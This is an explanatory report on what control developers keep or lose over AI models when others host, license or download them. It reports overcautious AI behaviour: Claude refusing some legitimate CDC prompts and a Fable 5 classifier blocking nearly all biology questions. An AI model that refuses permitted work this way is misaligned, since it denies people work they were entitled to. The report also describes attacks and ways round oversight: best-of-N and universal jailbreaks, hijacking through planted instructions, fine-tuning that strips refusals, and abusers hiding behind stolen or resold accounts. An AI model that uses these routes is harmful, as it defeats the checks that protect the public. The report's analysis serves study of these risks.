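# AI models in use beyond their developer's control

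## What does a developer control, and when is that control lost?

Companies that train AI models usually offer them as a service. The model runs on the company's computers, and people send it requests over the internet. The company can monitor these requests, refuse some of them, block people who abuse the service, and correct or retire the model when it misbehaves. The company loses much of this control when somebody else runs the model, such as a cloud company or reseller that serves the users, or a customer that installs it on a private network. The developer has no control over a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

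### Weights, fine-tuning and who runs what

In all these cases, someone other than the developer gains access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers and runs them through billions of multiplications with the weights. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can therefore run the model, and the computer doesn't have to be unusual. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two language models for anyone to download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one has 117 billion weights and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, about what a good laptop has.

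Whoever has the weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Developers fine-tune their own models before launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes responses, OpenAI scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of this stage.

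Outsiders can use the same technique. They can fine-tune the smaller gpt-oss model on consumer hardware, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. In September 2025 that page showed 3.6 million downloads of the larger model in a month and 62 fine-tuned versions. Modified copies like these are called derivative models. The download figure is not a count of users, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly.

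A hosted model's weights stay on the host's computers, and users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface (an API). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a finer scale, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their training data and code. One step between these covers hosted models that customers can fine-tune without holding the weights. The scale also separates "open-weight" from "open source". Most developers who publish weights do not release their training data and code, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licence conditions.

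In this report, the developer is whoever trained the model, the deployer is whoever runs it or offers it to others, and the user is whoever types the requests. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. If a hospital downloads gpt-oss and sets it up for its doctors, OpenAI is still the developer, but the hospital is the deployer. Someone who runs the model on a laptop for their own use is both deployer and user.

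### What a host can do

A developer that hosts its own model has seven levers.

- See use: scan what users send and what the model answers, and keep logs in which patterns of abuse can show up.
- Identify users: require an account, a payment method or proof of identity, so that a request leads back to somebody.
- Filter: run a separate program that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful answers before they reach the user.
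- Limit rates: cap how much one account can ask for in a given time, which slows anyone working at scale.
- Ban: close the account of someone who breaks the rules.
- Repair: change the model, its standing instructions or its filters for every user at once.
- Withdraw: stop serving the model, or go back to an earlier version.

Hosts use these controls constantly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That figure measures activity and gives little indication of how much harm the bans prevented. It counts accounts rather than people, and it includes bans for violating the terms of service or the limits on supported regions, as well as bans for harmful use.

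A developer's safeguards can also fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hosting a model does not make it safe, but it gives the developer a chance to notice a failure and respond to it.

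Filters, usage monitoring, identity checks and bans are deployment-side safeguards, which operate outside the model's weights. Refusal training and the choice of training data are built-in safeguards because they shape the weights themselves. When someone downloads the weights, only the built-in safeguards come with them.

### How the setting changes the levers

The developer often does not have these controls to begin with. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, lists identity controls, rate limits and monitoring as tools of the cloud or API provider. The developer decides whether to release the model and in what form.

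The table describes control from the developer's point of view. "Kept" means the developer can act alone. "Weakened" means the developer needs another party's cooperation or a working connection, or can affect only some of the model's use. "Lost" means the developer cannot act on the copy in question.

| Where the model runs | See use | Identify users | Filter | Limit rates | Ban | Repair | Withdraw |
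|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Another company's cloud | weakened | weakened | weakened | weakened | weakened | weakened | weakened |
| Private installation | lost | weakened | weakened | lost | weakened | weakened | weakened |
| Phone or laptop (inside the developer's app) | weakened | weakened | weakened | lost | weakened | weakened | weakened |
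| Resold access | weakened | weakened | kept | weakened | weakened | kept | kept |
| Published weights | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |

These are typical cases, and a contract can change them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deal with the US military that allows deployment only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (equipment in the field). Under the deal, OpenAI runs the safety systems itself, including classifiers it can update (programs that sort requests and answers into harmful and harmless). OpenAI evidently thinks that where a model runs matters a good deal for control.

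In a private installation, the developer knows which organisation signed the contract but not which employee is using the model. The developer can offer updates, but the customer decides when to install them. A phone app can send reports to the developer and download corrections while it is online. When access is resold, requests still reach the developer's computers, so filters and fixes work on all of them. However, thousands of people may be using a single account.

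Even where the bottom row has "lost", a developer can still release a corrected version of the model, or a filter to go with it, after publication, but nobody has to install either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes release as a transfer of these levers from the developer to the people downstream. A bank that runs gpt-oss on its own servers can log and filter its staff's use of the model, and ban staff from using it, as strictly as OpenAI could, but someone who runs the model himself to commit fraud will do none of this.

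A developer can also lose control if someone steals or leaks the weights of a hosted model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025. A thief could do everything that someone who downloads published weights can, possibly with a more capable model.

### Why publication is irreversible

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show why it matters whether a developer can repair or withdraw a model. On Thursday, April 24, the company began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host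 puts before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's tests had not stopped the launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. The company recognised the sycophancy only once the public was using the model. The damage was limited because OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

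OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it warned that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get around refusals, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". For this reason, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the release with that of GPT-4o in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. If gpt-oss had turned out to have a fault like GPT-4o's, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked hosting sites to take down the old one. A takedown deters casual users, but more determined ones can look for a copy that somebody has saved or uploaded elsewhere.

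Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any later time but cannot close a model once it is open. Waiting therefore keeps both options available, but it disadvantages the people who would have used the model in the meantime.

### Why people want models that nobody else controls

Some of the demand for locally run models comes from concern for privacy. A deployer that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient files or client letters to another company's servers. OpenAI's early partners for gpt-oss, including the telecoms company Orange, looked into hosting it on their own premises. A local model also works where the internet connection is poor or absent.

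Others want to fine-tune a model for uses that a large developer may never get round to, such as a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Researchers want the weights because much of the work on how models function inside requires them, and an API does not provide them. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. Price also matters. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a 2026 Mozilla report in which open models account for 20% of usage, by volume of text, but only 4% of revenue.

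A developer's power to withdraw a model is a risk to businesses that have built on it. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and barred all users outside the United States, and that Anthropic halted access. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy in this way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists providers' inability to change or discontinue a model already in use among the benefits of open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models spread power more widely and reduce single points of failure.

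The benefits and risks of publishing a model's weights come from the same property, so a developer cannot provide the benefits without the risks. This is easy to accept when a model is too weak to do serious harm, but it gets harder as open-weight models improve. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

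### Three ways for things to go wrong

Someone who wants to misuse a model, for example to write malware or make abusive images, may pick one that nobody monitors. A host would try to spot the misuse in its logs, trace it to an account and close that account. With a downloaded copy, there are no logs to search unless the abuser keeps them.

A model can also fail without anyone intending harm, when users give it a language, type of document or situation that the tests did not cover. The GPT-4o update was a failure of this kind. OpenAI had no malicious user to ban, and dealt with the fault by noticing and repairing it. Such faults last longer when the model is out of the developer's reach, because a fix reaches only the deployers who choose to adopt it. Many applications are built on a small number of base models, so a flaw in one model can appear in many products.

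Finally, the safeguards may stop working, which makes both of the other problems worse. A deployer can leave out the filters. Fine-tuning can remove refusal training, even when no attacker is involved. Tse and colleagues class this second case as an accident risk, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork may therefore make it less cautious without knowing it. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation covers only one set of weights. A model that passed can have derivatives that would have failed, and no mechanism ensures that anyone tests those before people use them.

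## How do hosted and licensed models slip out of their developer's sight?

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still know very little about how people use it. It may sell access through a cloud company, promise customers not to keep their text, or install the model on a network that the developer's staff cannot access. Some users also conceal their identity by using other people's accounts. The table describes the typical situation for each route, though individual contracts differ.

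| Route | Who can see the prompts | Who can stop a user | What the developer learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's cloud | The customer, sometimes the cloud company | The cloud company | Statistics at most |
| Contract without stored prompts | Automatic filters, at the moment of the request | The developer or the cloud company | That a filter reacted, but not the text |
| Private or classified installation | The customer | The customer | What the customer or a contractor reports |
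| Model built into a phone | The phone's owner | The phone maker, through an update | What the phone or its owner reports |
| Resold access, stolen credentials, false accounts | The developer, often the reseller too | The developer, by closing the account | The text, but not who wrote it |

### Clouds run by other companies

Many businesses use Claude or OpenAI's models through a cloud company they already buy computing from. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model, and Amazon copies the software for running it into accounts that only the Bedrock team can access. The developer therefore can't see the logs, the prompts or the answers.

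Amazon, then, has to notice when a Bedrock customer abuses Claude. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provided only for automatic checks. Classifiers sorted prompts and answers by type of harm, but nobody read the prompts or answers, and Bedrock didn't store them. Amazon could share anonymised classifier statistics with developers, which might have shown Anthropic that requests about malware were rising, but not which customers were sending them. When Amazon suspected a violation, it emailed the address on the customer's account, and it could suspend customers who did not reply or comply.

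Amazon has made its monitoring of hosted models stricter, but this does not let Anthropic or OpenAI see any more of the traffic to their models. In November 2026, the European Sovereign Cloud version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provided for storing all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, for up to 30 days. Automated systems search this traffic for abuse, and Amazon's staff may read what the systems flag. For OpenAI's models, Bedrock stores only flagged traffic. The storage rule excludes gpt-oss, which customers could download to avoid monitoring. Amazon does not share the stored text with the developers.

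Anthropic also sells a service called Claude Platform on AWS, and it handles that service's retained data itself, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Two firms can therefore use the same model through the same cloud company while Anthropic can examine the traffic of only one.

### Contracts without stored prompts

Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, don't want anyone to keep their text. Under a "zero data retention" contract, the host processes a request, returns the answer and stores neither, so it can't later review what was asked or answered. Filters can still work, because they act while the request is being processed. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to these customers too.

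On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering such contracts for its most capable models. It began requiring 30 days of storage on every platform that offered Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and has since extended the rule to their successors. Its reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. A filter that judges each request separately may block most of the variations and let one pass, without detecting that they were related. Anthropic also mentioned state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

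Anthropic restricted its own access to the data, so its employees can read a conversation only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks them to. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

Securosis, a security research firm, objected in June that regulated and European companies had chosen Bedrock because developers never saw their data, and that the change removed the reason to use it. Under the November terms, Anthropic still doesn't receive the stored text from Bedrock, so the objection is too strong on that point. But customers are still worse off, because text that nobody used to keep is now stored for a month, and a reviewer, a court or a thief might gain access to it.

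Anthropic has since looked for a compromise. When it released Fable 5.1 around the start of September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies, and Anthropic's systems can still monitor it, as The Stack reported. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can also choose to hold the encryption keys and to allow only automated review. The scheme is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. By November 23 enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

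While the scheme rolls out, eligible customers may use the Fable models for internal business purposes with no storage, on Bedrock until December 31, 2026. Anthropic evidently thinks it can do without these customers' traffic for a few months. It can withdraw the option if it finds misuse.

Customer-held storage seems well suited to a bank with one dishonest employee, since the bank wants to catch that person as much as Anthropic does. It seems much weaker when the customer is the abuser, because the abuser controls the evidence. How well it works depends a lot on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

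### What anonymised summaries can find

Developers can detect some kinds of misuse from statistics, without anyone's text or name. The privacy problem would be much smaller if they could detect the other kinds this way too.

Suppose a cloud service handles ten million requests a day, and its classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand. It raises 10,000 flags on a day with no abuse. If an attacker sends 300 variations of a forbidden prompt and the classifier catches every one, the total rises by 3%, which could easily be normal daily variation. The attacker is obvious, however, if the service counts flags by account, because 300 flags is far more than the one or so expected for a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a day.

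This requires the service to keep a running count for each account, but it doesn't have to keep any text. In April, AWS Bedrock was doing something similar, using classifier results to look for recurring behaviour without storing prompts. The developer cannot do the same with anonymised totals from the cloud company, because they don't show which flags came from the same customer.

Counting also works only if the classifier recognises the individual requests as suspicious. During an intrusion, each request may look like routine network administration, and the purpose may be clear only to a person or program that reads them together. A developer that learns of a new kind of attack can search earlier traffic for it only if somebody kept that traffic.

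Anonymised summaries of conversations are probably more useful for finding faults in a model than for finding people who abuse it. If thousands of users at different firms started to receive flattering answers, as they did after the GPT-4o update, or poor answers in one language, a summary could reveal the problem without identifying anybody. Rare events are harder to detect, because a summary has to leave out groups so small that a reader could guess who belongs to them, such as a few people trying to build a weapon.

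### Private and classified installations

When a customer installs a licensed model on its own servers, the customer can see all the prompts, but the developer depends on what the customer chooses to report. Classified military networks are the extreme case, because secrecy rules prevent the customer from reporting much even if it wants to. Anthropic's work for the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is unusually well documented because the two sides went to court.

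US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what Anthropic could see and do on those platforms, mostly as undisputed fact.

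The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the safeguards recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. Once the department had a model running, Anthropic could not access it, change it or shut it down.

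The remaining safeguard was the model's training. A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, suggests what training can do without a host's help. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. These refusals didn't depend on anyone at Anthropic monitoring the model. But they interfered with legitimate work, and Anthropic had to resolve the problem with its partners and the government.

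### The dispute between Anthropic and the defense department

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On February 24, 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems.

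A department memo justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The court found nothing in the record to support this claim, and the government backed away from it. A deployed Claude model does not change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before approving. On August 27 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism.

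Anthropic then lost a separate case under a broader law. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second exclusion by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes from the opinion. Anthropic had told the judges that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought that the law was meant for deceptive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing. The request was still pending on November 20.

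The rulings disagree less about control than their outcomes suggest. Neither depends on Anthropic being able to access or change a running copy. The appeals court was concerned about the company's influence over the next version. That influence matters to a customer worried about its supplier, but it does little to help a developer enforce a usage policy. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could have responded by withholding the next model, but only if it had learned about the surveillance.

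One episode suggests how Anthropic might have found out. The department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Whatever the executive meant, Anthropic had to ask another company how Claude had been used, and the department treated the question as a reason for distrust.

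### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day of the ban. It criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI expects to be able to check independently whether the department respects the limits, because its models run only in the cloud and it operates the safety systems itself. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Anthropic might have been able to do the same, but OpenAI is more likely to find out about a breach.

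The contract permits "all lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On March 2 the parties added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much this is worth. The contract passages that OpenAI published cover permitted uses but not who runs the classifiers or who may read the logs, so the public has only OpenAI's description of those points. In an internal memo leaked to the press, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though he was not a neutral observer, since he had just lost the department's business. The classifiers are also limited, because one might recognise a request to search location records but often could not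 tell whose records they were or whether a judge had approved the search.

The weapons limit raises a similar problem. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deployment rules out. But a planner could use a cloud model to choose targets hours before a launch. Whether that would break the contract depends on when law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing, even if the government later relaxes them.

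Google accepted looser terms in April 2026. It reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Under its contract, Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which cites reporting by The Information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they oppose mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. The contracts differ mainly in whether the developer could notice a violation and who controls the filters. Fortune (2026) lists xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would probably have alternatives to a developer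 that insists on more control.

### Models built into phones

Developers can also lose sight of models that run on phones. Apple and Google both build small language models into their phones, so that features such as summarising messages work without a connection and the messages stay on the device. The phone maker then sees no prompts unless the software sends reports back, and it can't update a phone that stays offline.

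If the phone maker has licensed the model from another company, that company hears about faults through the phone maker, if at all, and cannot ban users. The weights also sit in the phone's storage, where a skilled owner may be able to copy them unless the hardware prevents it. If an owner succeeded, the company could no more recall the copy than it could recall a published model.

### Resold access, stolen credentials and false accounts

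In the remaining cases the developer can read and filter the requests but doesn't know whom it is dealing with.

Much resale is legitimate. A software company may build a product on Claude and send all its customers' requests through one account. If one customer is a criminal, Anthropic sees the suspicious requests but needs the software company's help to find out who sent them. Closing the account would cut off everyone else who uses the product. Under terms agreed with Anthropic, some intermediaries can now offer zero data retention to their own business customers, which leaves Anthropic without the stored text as well as the user's identity.

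Some resale breaks the developer's rules, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre lists illicitly resold access among the ways attackers obtain models. When someone uses stolen credentials, the logs lead to the victim, and a ban stops the thief but also interrupts the victim's business. Amazon sends its questions about Bedrock use to the email address on the account. This may alert the rightful owner of a stolen account, but it alerts the abuser if the account was fake from the start.

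Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, which suggests that accounts are easy to open and that the company closes them in bulk. The total does not show how many were false or resold, and it excludes accounts that Anthropic failed to catch.

Stricter identity checks would make false accounts more expensive but would somewhat reduce honest users' privacy. They would do less about stolen accounts, whose owners have already passed the checks. To spot a thief, the developer has to notice a change in how the account is used, which is difficult if the developer has promised not to keep records of earlier use.

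## Which safeguards stop working when someone else runs the model?

A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards built into its weights. Protection then depends on how well the model refuses harmful requests and on what safeguards the deployer adds.

### One request in two settings

Suppose someone planning to attack a hospital asks a hosted model to write ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The leading services have roughly the same layers of safeguards against this.

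The user first needs an account, and the host can treat some accounts more strictly than others. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk. A classifier then checks the request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that if the company's classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model.

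If the classifier misses the request, the model may still refuse because of its training. If the model complies, another check may block its answer before it reaches the user. The host may also log the exchange, and a later review of the account can connect it with other suspicious requests and lead to a ban.

The same person could instead send the request to a downloaded model on a private computer. The table also includes a hospital that runs a downloaded model for its own staff.

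| Step | Hosted service | Hospital with a downloaded copy | Criminal with a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Account, sometimes proof of identity | Staff login | None |
| Input filter | Run by the host | If the hospital installs one | None |
| Model's refusal | Yes | Yes, unless fine-tuning weakens it | Until the criminal removes it |
| Output filter | Run by the host | If the hospital installs one | None |
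| Logging | Usual, unless a contract rules it out | If the hospital keeps logs | None |
| Account review | By the host | By the hospital | None |

Only the refusal remains in the last column. A rough calculation illustrates how much protection is lost even before anyone tampers with the model. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so 8.5% got past the model. If the input and output filters each missed one harmful request in ten, and the three layers failed independently, fewer than one request in a thousand (8.5% × 10% × 10%) would get through the hosted service. Without the filters, a hundred times as many would.

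The real difference is probably smaller, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to fool a filter may also fool the model. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Losing the identity check also makes refusals harder to design. Security professionals write attack code to test their clients' defences, and Anthropic points out that this differs from crime in who does the work and with whose permission. A host can block such requests by default and make exceptions for customers it has checked. The developer of a downloadable model has to choose one default for everybody, and a model that refuses to write attack code is less useful to professionals, while one that agrees also helps criminals.

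### Filters that anyone can download

Developers can publish a filter for deployers to run alongside a model. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text as permitted or forbidden. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language. The filter then applies it to a message, an answer or a whole conversation, and outputs its reasoning. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, for example. Because the policy isn't trained into the weights, the deployer can change it without retraining the filter.

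The French company Mistral released a smaller filter, Shieldstral, in August 2026. It has 3 billion weights, handles both text and images, and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). The deployer asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. Shieldstral computes a raw score for each answer, *y* for yes and *n* for no, and converts them into a probability of yes:

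P(yes) = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

If *y* is 2 and *n* is 0, the result is about 0.88. The deployer decides how high the result must be before the software blocks something. A homework app for children might block at 0.3, while a company that studies extremist propaganda might block only at 0.95.

The main model can run without either filter. The deployer has to install the filter as a second program, pass every request and answer through it, and decide what happens when it flags something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) leaves it to deployers to decide "how, if at all," to use the filter's conclusions. Mistral offers Shieldstral only for self-hosting, and OpenAI doesn't serve gpt-oss-safeguard through its API, so neither company can watch for abuse through the filter it published.

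A released filter is most useful when the deployer and the user are different people. For example, a pupil who uses a school's homework app can't switch off a filter on the school's server. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such safeguards trivial to disable, but still recommends them for preventing accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as components that companies can build into their products. In March 2026, OpenAI published teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard so that deployers who serve teenagers don't have to write their own.

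Still, a small deployer is unlikely to match a large host's safeguards. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. In its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find conversations on sensitive subjects, then examines those with a slower reasoning model. By October 2025, safety reasoning had used up to 16% of all computing in some launches. A company that downloads a model to save money may not want to spend that much on safety checks.

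Filters also need maintenance. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which frustrated people who only wanted help with a lab result. Over several weeks, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, and users received it automatically. A deployer with an overcautious filter has to tune it alone, which takes much longer than switching it off.

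### How well an unaltered model refuses

Since refusals are the main protection left on a private computer, it matters how well they work when the weights are first published. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the refusals of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

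CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without added filters, as a private deployer might. For comparison, it used the public versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models, with the companies' filters switched on.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them first as they were, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so even when they worked, they weren't much use to an attacker.

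The result was very different when the request didn't state a criminal purpose. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack in up to 300 messages. CAISI counted the messages before the model refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused. It seems to have learned to refuse people who state a bad purpose, and an attacker can leave that purpose out.

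GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer could count as a safeguard failure without helping anyone do harm.

CAISI compared a Z.ai model without filters to American models with them. Some of the difference may come from the filters, so the comparison doesn't show that Z.ai trains its models less carefully. It is still a fair comparison of what a user faces in each setting, which is what matters to someone looking for help with an attack.

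SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive cyber operations or dual-use biology, which can be used for both good and harm, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, The Next Web reported. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, and the results may differ because the two groups worded their tasks differently. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when they jointly tested it in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

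GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model is handling for somebody else. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's automated system tailored to the model were more successful, though GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did. A deployer has good reason to keep this protection, since the deployer would be the victim of an attack, but may want to remove refusals that block what the deployer wants to do.

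CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only prompts, not changes to the weights.

### Why refusals are shallow

A model acquires most of its knowledge early in training. Refusal training comes later, uses far less data and mostly leaves that knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Much of it also has good uses. For example, the information a model uses to explain to a medical student how ricin poisons a patient could also help a poisoner.

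*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which further training changed how a model refuses but preserved its internal representations of knowledge. Models can also encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still recognise that a request is harmful, a possibility that *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) raises. That recognition offers little protection if the model answers anyway.

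Refusal training is also shallow in that it mainly affects how an answer begins. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that refusals typically start within the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that safety training changes these early tokens much more than later ones. The model therefore gets less training in how to stop once it has begun to comply.

In a May 2026 test with Alice, an AI safety group, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded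 indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

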